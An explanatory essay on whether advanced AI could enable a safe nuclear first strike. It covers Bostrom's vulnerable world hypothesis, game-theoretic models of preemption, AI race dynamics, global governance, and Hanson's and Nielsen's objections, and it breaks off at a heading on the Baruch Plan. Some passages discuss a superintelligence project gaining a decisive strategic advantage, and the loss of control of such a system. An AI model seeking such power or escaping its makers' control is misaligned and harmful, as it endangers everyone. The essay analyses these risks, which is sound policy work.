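# Global governance of advanced AI as a remedy for first-strike incentives, and its risks

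## What is a safe first strike, and how could AI create one?

A safe first strike is an attack that destroys or disables a rival while leaving the attacker largely unharmed by retaliation. For decades the great nuclear powers have been unable to do this to one another, and strategists think this is much of the reason they have not gone to war with each other. If a new technology made it possible, two hostile states could each have reason to attack first, even if both preferred peace, because holding back would mean trusting the other to do the same.

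Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, used the term "safe first strike" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) for one way an invention could ruin civilization. He listed artificial intelligence (AI) among the technologies that might produce such a situation. He proposed effective global governance as a remedy, but granted that an institution with that much power could itself go badly wrong.

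### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. In other words, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's term for today's world order, in which states cannot police their own populations closely enough to stop every determined individual, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely, and a few people would wreck civilization even at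 great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Even the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population, and world GDP fell by only perhaps 15 per cent in the Great Depression. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

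A safe first strike is an example of what Nick Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability, a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so. (His other types are technologies that let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, technologies that tempt many people into slightly harmful acts that add up to disaster, and technologies with a hidden risk of causing devastation by accident.) The danger in Type-2a is that ordinary leaders with ordinary motives, such as fear of a neighbour, would launch an attack. If only one leader in a million would launch a nuclear attack, it would be tolerable for a handful of leaders to have the means.

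### Second-strike capability

Bostrom's example is the Cold War. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned towards striking the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis. Then both superpowers acquired a reasonably secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines helped most, because strategists thought it practically impossible to find and sink a whole fleet in an opening attack. The other options had drawbacks. For a while the United States kept nuclear bombers in the air at all times, which was expensive and risked accidents. Hardened silos, in large enough numbers, protected one side's missiles, but that many missiles also gave that side the means to disarm the other.

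Whoever struck first would come through relatively unscathed and destroy the other side if submarines were easy to track, if a nuclear explosion wrecked other nuclear weapons over a wider radius than it does now, and if nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Bostrom argues that mutual fear could then easily set off a rush to all-out war.

A little algebra makes the point exact. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is a game-theoretic model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that humans do. For comparison, it also models a nuclear standoff. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, $V$ the value of success, $D$ the destruction suffered if the strike fails, and $I$ a fixed cost of trying. Striking breaks even with waiting when

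$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

If $D$ is 100 and $I$ is ignored, a strike with a 10 per cent chance of success makes sense only if the prize is worth at least 900. At 50 per cent the prize would have to be worth 100, and at 95 per cent only about 5. A safe first strike is the limit in which $\pi$ approaches 1 and the harm from nuclear war drops out of the calculation. The formula slightly overstates the case for peace because it sets the value of waiting at zero. A state that expects to be attacked would value waiting far less, and might strike even for no prize.

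Part of Bostrom's counterfactual may have happened. He quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the navy knew where every Soviet submarine was. The United States did not attack then, or during its atomic monopoly in the late 1940s. Such an advantage can therefore exist for years without a war, although an incomplete advantage held by one side is a milder case than one in which either side could safely strike first and both know it.

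### AI that finds and disables retaliatory forces

AI could create an incentive to strike first in at least four ways. The most direct is by removing an enemy's second-strike capability. The striker would most likely be the state ahead in military AI, attacking deliberately to rid itself of a threat or to avoid being hit first in a crisis. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the possible methods in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A state could locate and destroy the whole enemy arsenal, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived.

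*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that AI could create a safe first strike, mainly by lowering the cost. An attacker has to find every submarine and mobile launcher, destroy every silo, prevent a launch on warning and intercept any missiles that survive. Pimpale thinks all of this is physically possible but has been too expensive. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. If AI took over the engineering, paperwork and analysis that make military hardware expensive, the country leading in AI might build an interceptor for $100,000 while its rival's missile still cost $1 million. The leader could then afford radar satellites that spot the wakes of submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also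 carry much smaller warheads, which by his estimate would cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against it.

Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, but his example needs a factor of a hundred. A tenfold cut would only make an interceptor cost the same as a missile. His evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies. One spends roughly half its budget on research and administration, and the other spends 70 per cent. Even eliminating those costs would not produce a tenfold saving. The rest would have to come from cheaper components and savings on white-collar work in manufacturing, which is plausible but much less certain. A rich leader might not need a favourable cost ratio, though, if it were willing to outspend its rival.

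The political scientist James Fearon argues the opposite in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He says a disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right together, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target, so an attacker cannot know $\pi$, however powerful its computers. The defender also has cheap countermeasures, including decoys, command systems cut off from outside networks, submarines moved into large lakes, and even bombs smuggled into the attacker's country in advance. Winter-Levy says in the interview with 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be ruinous. Destroying the enemy's leadership may not prevent retaliation either, since British submarines carry sealed instructions for that event and the Soviet Union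 built a system to trigger it automatically.

AI might also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could make military deception more effective and leave attackers less sure of what they see.

Much of this reassurance depends on the defender having time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that work on the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class is meant to serve until late in the century. A paper published by OpenAI supposes, as a thought experiment, that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. The science would then overtake these submarines before the last of the twelve went on its first patrol. Lalwani and Winter-Levy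 accept that "windows of vulnerability" could open if AI advances faster than states can adapt. Some would be hard to notice, because a state could get better at reading the satellite images it already collects without building anything its rivals could see.

There is also an older disagreement about what counts as a "safe" strike. The most common view among academics is that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal is worthless, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. American policy, however, has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If a leader takes the second view, AI could make a first strike tempting without making it perfect.

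A confident disarming strike against Russia or the United States looks unlikely while AI changes things gradually. Small and less sophisticated arsenals are in more danger. Fear of such a strike is itself harmful, because states that worry about their deterrent may build more warheads, drive their launchers faster or let junior officers decide to fire, all of which make an accident more likely. Fearon also expects the risk to come less from a planned attack than from two frightened governments in a crisis.

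### A decisive strategic advantage

The argument about time matters most if AI progress becomes abrupt. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that improves AI, which makes progress very fast. This could soon lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate the world. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

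Here the striker is the winner of the race, or the government behind it. Its motive could be ambition or a wish never to face a rival with the same power. It would intend to subdue others, but perhaps not to kill anyone. This fits Bostrom's scheme awkwardly, because a bloodless disarmament, like Pimpale's strike with small warheads, would fall far below the threshold for devastation if it worked. The devastation would come from a failed attempt, or from a victim that saw the strike coming and fired first.

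Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two degrees of power that superintelligence could give a state. In "subnuclear dominance", the state has overwhelming cyberweapons and drones, but its rivals keep their nuclear deterrent. In a "strategic monopoly", they lose the deterrent too. Fearon doubts that subnuclear dominance amounts to domination. He cites North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even though its population is 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise finds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable.

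Forethought's scenario assumes the second case, and the two sides partly fail to address each other's arguments about it. Fearon objects that policy discussion is impossible if people may assume that AGI has any ability the laws of physics allow. But he concedes that some abilities, such as mind control of a country's leaders, would defeat every precaution he can think of. Forethought calls its list speculative and says that nobody knows how fast or how concentrated an intelligence explosion would be. The need for factories, testing and military training would still slow the winner down, though nobody can estimate well by how much.

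### An attack on the leader's AI project

A state that believes AI could give its rival a decisive advantage has a reason to attack before that happens. The likely attacker is the state that is behind, acting out of fear. It would use anything from malware to missiles against data centres, chip plants, power supplies, AI models or researchers. It would want to limit the damage, so devastation would come from escalation that neither side intended. Some strategists hope that a standing threat of such sabotage could keep the peace. An attack like this is not strictly a *safe* first strike, because the victim can still retaliate, but the attacker thinks waiting would be worse.

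Leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than what AI can do. Karl Mueller argues, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that fear of a rival soon being able to launch a disarming strike could prompt an attack, even if such a strike is a fantasy. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out conditions that raise or lower this pressure. The newsletter Import AI (2025) summarized the paper as concluding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) accordingly treats the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as itself a security risk.

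Timing makes the problem worse. Pimpale notes that sabotage only works before the leader has trained the systems that matter, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

Still, Mueller gives reasons why China might not attack an American project. China might prefer to follow closely and copy it, or doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. CNAS finds that AGI is the guiding aim in Silicon Valley but not yet in China. The think tank also advises the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, so some on the leading side are considering prevention too.

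### A race in which everyone shares the risk

In the remaining route, a country attacks no one but may run a catastrophically risky experiment because it fears a rival will run it first. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations correctly indicated that it would not. But in 1954 a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 or so, because American scientists had misjudged one isotope of lithium. Bostrom combines the two stories into a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo". Suppose the wartime scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that the first bomb would end all life, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and they might have gone ahead.

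Bostrom counts this as a form of Type-2a vulnerability in which the harm is a risk of catastrophe. A developer proceeds to keep a rival from getting there first, though nobody wants the catastrophe. He gives a race to superintelligence as a possible real case, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

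The nuclear formula shows why fear does not restrain an AGI race the way it restrains nuclear powers. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds its fire avoids the destruction $D$, so a larger $D$ makes it more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that in the AGI race the danger stays the same whether or not one side waits, because the rival will carry on. A state therefore faces the same $D$ whether it races or waits, and $D$ cancels out of the comparison. Only the gap between winning and losing remains, and it is enormous because the model assumes that the loser ends up with roughly nothing.

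Both assumptions are debatable. A careful leader might run a smaller risk than a careless one, so the danger could depend on who wins. If Fearon is right that a state with submarines and warheads keeps its independence no matter who builds AGI first, such a state can survive losing the race, and its government has much less reason to risk everyone's lives to win.

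## Why would global governance remove the incentive to strike?

If Fearon is wrong and AI does make retaliation unreliable, governments will face an incentive to attack that none of them can remove alone. Bostrom thinks only an institution able to bind states could remove it reliably. He argues by elimination, finding that most ways of making the world safe from a black-ball technology do little when the danger comes from states with ordinary reasons to strike.

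### Four ways to stabilize the world

Bostrom writes that humanity could, in principle, do four things. It could restrict technological development. It could change people's motives, so that fewer actors had such different aims. States could police their own populations well enough to stop any individual or small group from carrying out a forbidden act. Or the world could set up effective global governance, meaning a reliable capacity to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake, even states with strong incentives to break an agreement or refuse to sign it.

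Giving up technology in general would mean ending invention almost everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. He is more sympathetic to selective restraint, such as discouraging research into enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material cheaper. But if attack still beats defence once both are fully developed, selective restraint only delays the danger. It may also restrain the wrong people. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, points out that a ban on laser enrichment would mostly stop companies like GE and Hitachi, which want it for nuclear power, while North Korea or Iran carried on. Restraint is even harder for two rival powers, because whichever one gives up a weapon exposes itself to the other. They could safely hold back only if something enforced the agreement on both, which would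 already be a form of governance between states.

Changing motives is a more promising way to prevent first strikes than to prevent most other dangers, because only a handful of governments could launch a disarming strike. Making even a few of them more peaceable would help a great deal. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home, by contrast, moral improvement would have to reach almost every potential mass murderer. Bostrom says the situation would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks this would be difficult to achieve and offers no method.

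Domestic surveillance does little to prevent a first strike, because a government that controls everything inside its borders may be the one planning the attack. Strong states may even have made war worse, since, as Bostrom notes, the bloodiest wars between states depended on efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda. Better surveillance might help indirectly by making it easier to check that countries are keeping arms treaties. But he thinks it just as plausible that better surveillance would do more harm than good unless states also had a reliable way to settle disputes.

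Global governance is the only option left. Deterrence is not on the list because, in this scenario, technology has already destroyed it. If both sides can still retaliate, neither can safely strike first, and this part of the argument does not apply.

### A game between two frightened states

Bostrom describes the safe first strike as a collective action problem. Every state would be better off if none attacked, but each has a reason to attack. He finds it plausible that states would fail to solve this problem without effective global governance, given how often they have failed at easier ones. A game with invented numbers shows why each state has a reason to attack.

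Two states each decide whether to wait or strike. If both wait, each scores 0. If only one strikes, the attacker scores −5 and the victim scores −100. The attacker's score is negative because even an unanswered nuclear attack would do the attacker some harm. Bostrom mentions radioactive fallout and a worldwide depression. If both decide to strike, each has an even chance of striking first, so each has an expected score of −52.5, the average of −5 and −100. In the table, the first number in each cell is State A's score and the second is State B's.

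| | State B waits | State B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −5 |
| **State A strikes** | −5, −100 | −52.5, −52.5 |

Let $p$ be State A's estimate of the chance that State B will strike. Waiting is worth $-100p$ on average. Striking is worth

$$-5(1-p) - 52.5p = -5 - 47.5p.$$

Striking is therefore better when $52.5p > 5$, which means when $p$ is above about 9.5 per cent.

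Peace is the best outcome for both states in this game, and a state that trusts its rival has no reason to break it. But war is stable too, because a state that expects an attack does better by striking. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), compared this kind of situation to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters eat well only if they all cooperate to trap the stag. He argued that without an authority to make and enforce international law, states can end up worse off than they need to be, even if they would all like to keep things as they are.

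Even a low annual risk of attack can put a state above the 9.5 per cent threshold. A state that estimates the risk at 1 per cent a year, and expects the danger to last ten years, faces a total risk of about 9.6 per cent. If it had to make one final choice now, it should strike. A real government could wait and decide later, so the game understates the value of waiting, provided the government does not lose the chance to strike first in the meantime.

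A small initial chance of attack might also grow as each side takes the other's fear into account, a process Thomas Schelling (1958) studied in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. Suppose State A sees a 5 per cent chance that State B is determined to attack and, if it is not, a 5 per cent chance that it will strike out of fear. Neither risk alone would justify striking first, but the combined risk of 9.75 per cent would. If State B can follow this reasoning, it should now expect an attack and strike as well.

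Secrecy makes such estimates worse. A government that can count a rival's missile silos in satellite photographs may have little idea what is running in the rival's data centres. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the opacity of AGI weapons and the possibly irreversible advantage of deploying them first together create a "digital first-strike" incentive that existing treaties cannot address.

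### Retaliation, penalties and conquest

The amount of fear needed to provoke a strike depends on how much a strike costs the attacker. If a state that attacks a waiting rival loses $s$ instead of 5, striking pays only when

$$p > \frac{2s}{100+s}.$$

With assured retaliation, the attacker loses as much as the victim, so $s$ is 100 and the threshold is 100 per cent. Even a state certain of being attacked gains nothing by going first. Secure missile submarines gave the superpowers this kind of retaliation. Weaker retaliation gives partial protection. If the surviving weapons could inflict a loss of 20, a state would gain from striking first only if it put the chance of being attacked above 33 per cent. Friendlier motives also raise the threshold, because a government that cares about the people it would kill counts their deaths as part of $s$.

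An outside authority could deter first strikes by penalizing any state that strikes. If the expected penalty is $F$, striking pays only when $52.5p > 5 + F$. An expected penalty of 5.5 is therefore enough to deter a state that sees a 20 per cent chance of attack, and 47.5 is enough whatever the state believes about its rival.

An average penalty of 47.5 is harder to impose than it looks. A state certain of attack has an even chance of being destroyed before it can strike, and punishing a state that has already lost everything is useless. The penalty would therefore have to fall entirely on states that managed to strike first. To average 47.5, it would have to be 95 in those cases, which is everything the successful attacker has left, and the authority would have to impose it without fail. If punishment were its only tool, an authority facing two terrified states would need to be as destructive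 and as reliable as the submarines it replaced, so it would do much better to reduce their fear first.

Calming the two states would not be enough if a successful attacker also gained something worth, say, 10. Striking a waiting rival would then be worth +5, compared with 0 for peace. Striking would also be better if the rival strikes, since it gives −47.5 on average instead of −100. Each state therefore does better by attacking, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up at −47.5 when they could have had 0. The same happens with any gain above 5. This changes the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by betraying the other even if it trusts it completely.

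Bostrom notes that a nuclear first strike is attractive today mainly because it would relieve the attacker's fear of being struck first. Some scholars think peace has lasted partly because conquest became less profitable in the post-industrial era. Bostrom imagines technologies that could make it more profitable again, such as automated manufacturing that raises the value of raw materials. A decisive strategic advantage would be a far greater gain. Governments that expected one would have a reason to attack even rivals they did not fear, so reassurance alone would not remove the incentive to strike.

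### The "trivial" solution

Bostrom writes that the solution "becomes trivial" with effective global governance, which would forbid every state to use the dangerous technology destructively. In the nuclear case, the governing institution would order all states to dismantle their weapons and would set up inspections as intrusive as necessary to guarantee that no state rebuilt them. Alternatively, it could keep its own nuclear arsenal as a buffer against breakout, in which one state rushes to acquire the prohibited weapons.

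Inspection mainly reduces fear. If State A can see that State B has no weapons, its estimate of $p$ falls, and if State A has none either, it cannot strike. But a ban makes cheating more valuable. In a world without nuclear weapons, a state that secretly built twenty could use them without fear of a nuclear reply. Inspectors would therefore have to be good enough to keep every government's suspicion below the threshold, and a few missed warheads would matter far more than they do now. The institution addresses this problem by threatening to punish cheaters with its own arsenal. But it could then attack any disarmed state safely, so its members would have to trust whoever gave the orders. Bostrom also accepts that complete nuclear disarmament might require limits on conventional forces to preserve the military balance.

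Bostrom defines effective global governance as an ability to make states cooperate even when they have strong incentives not to. Such governance would, by definition, solve a problem in which states have strong incentives not to cooperate. The proposal does not explain how anyone could create this ability, which is the hardest part, and Bostrom says openly that he will discuss the difficulties only briefly.

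The incentives that make states want to strike would also make them reluctant to join. A state that expects to be able to disarm its rivals in three years has the most to lose from an inspection regime, and the regime would be almost useless without that state. The authority would also need to survive an attack. AI that let one state find and destroy a superpower's submarines might also let it find and destroy the authority's arsenal. The authority would then need a secure second-strike capability, which the technology has supposedly made impossible. It could avoid this problem only by keeping a technological lead over every member or by stopping members from acquiring the dangerous technology at all.

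Bostrom's argument shows that even a world of well-run national governments could destroy itself, since good government at home does not remove the incentive to strike. It also shows that an institution must be able to change that incentive to count as a solution. A body that can only publish reports and pass resolutions would not change it.

### Why Bostrom thinks the world should start early

Bostrom doubts that the world would act in time if it waited until the danger was obvious. Throughout the Cold War, for example, both superpowers knew that an accident or a crisis could kill most of their citizens. Getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons would have reduced the danger substantially and saved perhaps more than ten trillion dollars. Yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament.

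Perhaps nuclear weapons were not dangerous enough to force an agreement, and a more dangerous technology might be. Bostrom calls this shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization. Greater danger might increase the will to cooperate, but the technology might also increase the reward for cheating. In the game, a larger gain from conquest makes an agreement more necessary but also harder to keep.

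International institutions are also slow to build. Governments have to understand why they need an agreement, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up bodies to carry it out. Holdouts can delay this for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. But protection could be needed soon after a danger becomes clear to everyone. Bostrom says it could even be needed before then, if people can plausibly deny the danger or if explaining it publicly would itself be dangerous. He therefore thinks it unwise to rely on governments to improvise once the threat is visible.

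The historical record is mixed. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but other prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz, thought the risk was always very low. If Waltz was right, the failure to disarm cost money but wasn't very dangerous. Governments have also sometimes cooperated well. Bostrom himself mentions the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that successfully dealt with the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, although keeping those chemicals would not have given any country a military advantage.

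Bostrom's worry about denial applies to AI better than his worry about silence. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). In October 2025, another public statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. People have been giving warnings for years, but governments may not agree on what the warnings mean until one of them is close to winning the AI race.

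A powerful institution created early could do harm as soon as it exists, perhaps long before the danger it is meant to prevent arises. Bostrom discusses this risk most fully for domestic surveillance. He suggests building the capacity in advance without using most of it, but admits that this would leave a system of "turnkey totalitarianism" that somebody could switch on. An unused global arsenal would raise much the same concern.

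### What the argument does not establish

Bostrom calls the argument a *pro tanto* reason for stronger global governance, meaning that other considerations could outweigh it. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he leaves that open. He says "almost nothing" about the downsides because he thinks people already appreciate them, though he lists a few, such as capture by a pernicious ideology. He does not judge whether strong global governance would be desirable overall.

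Critics sometimes attribute a stronger claim to Bostrom. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* presents him as arguing that even a small credence in the hypothesis would require continuous surveillance of everyone on earth. A reader of the paper objected, correctly for the passage in question, that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only in the case of a biological technology so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. Preventing a first strike by a state would not require watching ordinary citizens unless inspectors had no other way to find the weapons.

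The institution Bostrom proposes could also have a narrower role than a world government. It would need to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the development of potential black-ball technologies and manage the worst problems of the global commons. It would not need to make states cooperate on other matters, or even to be legitimate. Bostrom says that, as far as this argument goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

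This concession is awkward. A state could reach that position by winning a race to superintelligence, or by carrying out a successful first strike. The argument cannot distinguish an institution that prevents such a strike from an empire that results from one. A leading power could even use it to justify racing, on the grounds that its victory would end the dangerous competition. To prefer a shared institution, one needs further reasons, such as the deaths a strike would cause or the way a conqueror would treat the conquered. (In 2025 Bostrom himself described a more specific model for AGI, based on broadly shared investment.)

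### One narrow power or a world authority

Bostrom's conclusion is about a *general* ability to cope with black balls. If nobody knows what the next one will be, it makes sense to want an institution that can handle any of them, but a single known danger may need less. He suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely, while warning that these would cover only some cases and might not last. For a first strike made possible by AI, the argument supports some dependable way of controlling that danger, and a world state would be only one way of doing so.

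How much power a global authority would need depends on why states are racing. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they race. They vary how far ahead the leader is, how much it gains by winning, how costly a loss of control would be, and how uncertain the technology is. In what they call "safe harmony", both governments fear catastrophe enough to pause out of self-interest, so no authority is necessary. In a "trust" game, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race but are afraid of pausing alone. Good evidence of what the other is doing might be enough to get both to pause.

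The model also includes two cases in which good information will not stop the race and somebody has to change the rewards. In the first, winning matters more to both sides than the risk of catastrophe, so racing is the only stable outcome, especially if they are nearly level. In the second, the leader is far enough ahead to pause, but a rival that is less afraid of catastrophe may carry on in the hope of overtaking it. The researchers think pausing is becoming more attractive, because open letters and opinion polls show growing concern about losing control of AI. This is at best indirect evidence of what a frightened government would do, and they accept that there is currently limited room for a stable pause.

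*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also treats the race as a problem of trust. It argues that a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, so the military power that usually motivates the race is also a reason to stop. It says verification should be feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy. That separation is hard to believe while the leading developers are companies selling AI to the public. If the dangerous system is also a commercial product, inspectors will need access to much more of a country's economy.

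A narrow mandate can therefore still require a great deal of power. Even an authority that dealt only with advanced AI would have to overrule the strongest state on earth on a question that state considered vital to its survival. An institution able to do that could probably use its power for other purposes too. The risk is smaller if it controls something limited, such as the supply of specialized chips, than if it commands an army or a superintelligence of its own. Bostrom's argument does not require the authority to have either of these, though his phrase "whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary" does not rule them out.

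### Robin Hanson's objections

In November 2018, while Bostrom's paper was still a draft, the economist Robin Hanson objected to Bostrom's decision to leave the downsides aside, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Researchers have written a great deal about the advantages and disadvantages of more government. Hanson argued that if Bostrom looks to the distant future for new advantages, somebody should look there for new disadvantages too. Bostrom claims to have found only one reason among many, so the objection does not refute him, but it does mean that his paper alone cannot justify creating an actual institution.

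Hanson gives an example of such a disadvantage in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*. Powerful leaders sometimes destroy their own communities, deliberately or through muddled thinking. If one of many independent powers destroys itself, others take its place, but a world government would have no successor. Even a small annual risk adds up, so an authority with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of ending civilization would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

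The same calculation is an argument against having rival powers if each can destroy the rest of the world along with itself. If two states each carry a one-in-a-thousand annual risk of ending civilization, it has only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Hanson accepts that this danger already exists among nuclear powers. Competition protects civilization only if one state can fail without destroying the others. A first strike that is safe for the attacker is a further problem for his view, because the attacker survives and may take over its victims' territory. Competition could then still leave a single ruler, which would be the state most ready to attack.

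Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Some unlikely but extreme scenarios can support more government and others can support less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. This makes it seriously difficult to assign a probability to a disarming strike by AI. The problem is less serious for a disarming nuclear strike, which military planners studied for decades and sometimes thought they could carry out.

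His doubts about the evidence mostly concern whether small groups can do more and more damage. He says he has yet to see data showing this, and quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for such a trend and did not find a strong one. That question matters for bombs that anyone could build, but has little bearing on first strikes, where the potential attackers are few and already well armed. The useful evidence about first strikes would be whether states are getting better at finding one another's submarines and missile launchers.

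Hanson's strongest point against the word "trivial" is that existing institutions deal especially badly with extreme scenarios. He cites the policy world's response to fears about nanotechnology. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says present forms of government do not seem able to manage a whole world and would face strong resistance if they tried, so a world government of that kind probably would not last long. He would worry more about a much more competent form, if somebody invented one, because it might pursue bad goals very effectively. Yet his reply to Bostrom also suggests that the best lesson may be to make better governance a priority, so that people can have more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks. He and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether the world should give its institutions more power before they have improved.

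### Michael Nielsen's alternative

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but dislikes Bostrom's remedy. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilization is very unlikely to discover anything that makes its own destruction almost inevitable, even if it stays semi-anarchic. He says most technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it. He suspects there are other ways out of a vulnerable world, but does not choose one.

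Ubiquitous surveillance troubles Nielsen most. He asks whether someone could design a system that detected catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much freedom as they have now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", although he means very strong safeguards rather than a mathematical proof. Bostrom had suggested a similar system, which would need approval from several independent parties before it could operate and would show each official only the information they needed.

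In a later talk, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is rather than whether it is, since the answer changes with its technology and institutions. Companies supply safety well when customers can see the danger and will punish them for it, as in aviation, but they supply too little when the harm is slow or falls on everyone. Nielsen expects AI to speed up the discovery of new dangers, while society's defences will often still improve only as fast as institutions change. This supports Bostrom's point about timing. But Nielsen would not rely on trusted governing authorities, which he regards as a single point of failure and likely to lead to authoritarianism. He wants the technology itself to enforce the limits. One example is a method of nuclear inspection that lets a country prove a fact about a warhead without revealing how the warhead works.

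Tools like this could make a ban on AI weapons more acceptable, because a state could show that it was complying without revealing its secrets. That might be enough in the stag-hunt version of the game, but not where a state would gain from conquest. Inspections can detect a violation, but someone still has to respond to it, and no inspection system can make a state admit inspectors if it is determined to refuse. Nielsen hardly discusses this case because his work is mostly about small groups with cheap recipes for mass destruction.

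*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* assumes that every dangerous invention has at least one antidote, and argues that faster and broader technological progress makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time. Vaccines against engineered diseases fit this idea well, but missile defence fits it badly because a shield that protects a country from attack also protects it from retaliation, so it can make rivals expect a first strike. Submarines that are harder to find would be a better antidote, because they protect a country's ability to retaliate without threatening anyone else's.

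Nielsen suggests developing ideas for a global authority now but not building it yet. AI disasters in the next decade or two could make politically possible what looks unrealistic today, and the ideas would then be ready. This would avoid creating a powerful institution too soon. But it depends on the world getting a warning disaster and surviving it, and a successful first strike might leave no chance to build the authority afterwards.

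Nielsen and Bostrom also draw different lessons from the Cold War. Nielsen credits the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed nuclear dangers, with helping to bring about treaties that he thinks probably saved many lives. Bostrom emphasizes how many weapons remained. But the superpowers made those treaties while each could still retaliate against the other. A state that cheated might gain an advantage, but it was unlikely to escape destruction if it attacked. If AI removed that protection before rivals negotiated, they would take a much greater risk each time they trusted one another.

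## What did the Baruch Plan propose, and why did it fail?

The Baruch Plan, named after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it, has been governments' only serious attempt to put a decisive weapon under international ownership. It came before nuclear deterrence existed. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was hurrying to build its own. That June the American government proposed that an international authority should run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry in every country, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The plan is the closest precedent for the kind of institution Bostrom has in mind, but it had effectively failed within about six months.

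### The first proposals

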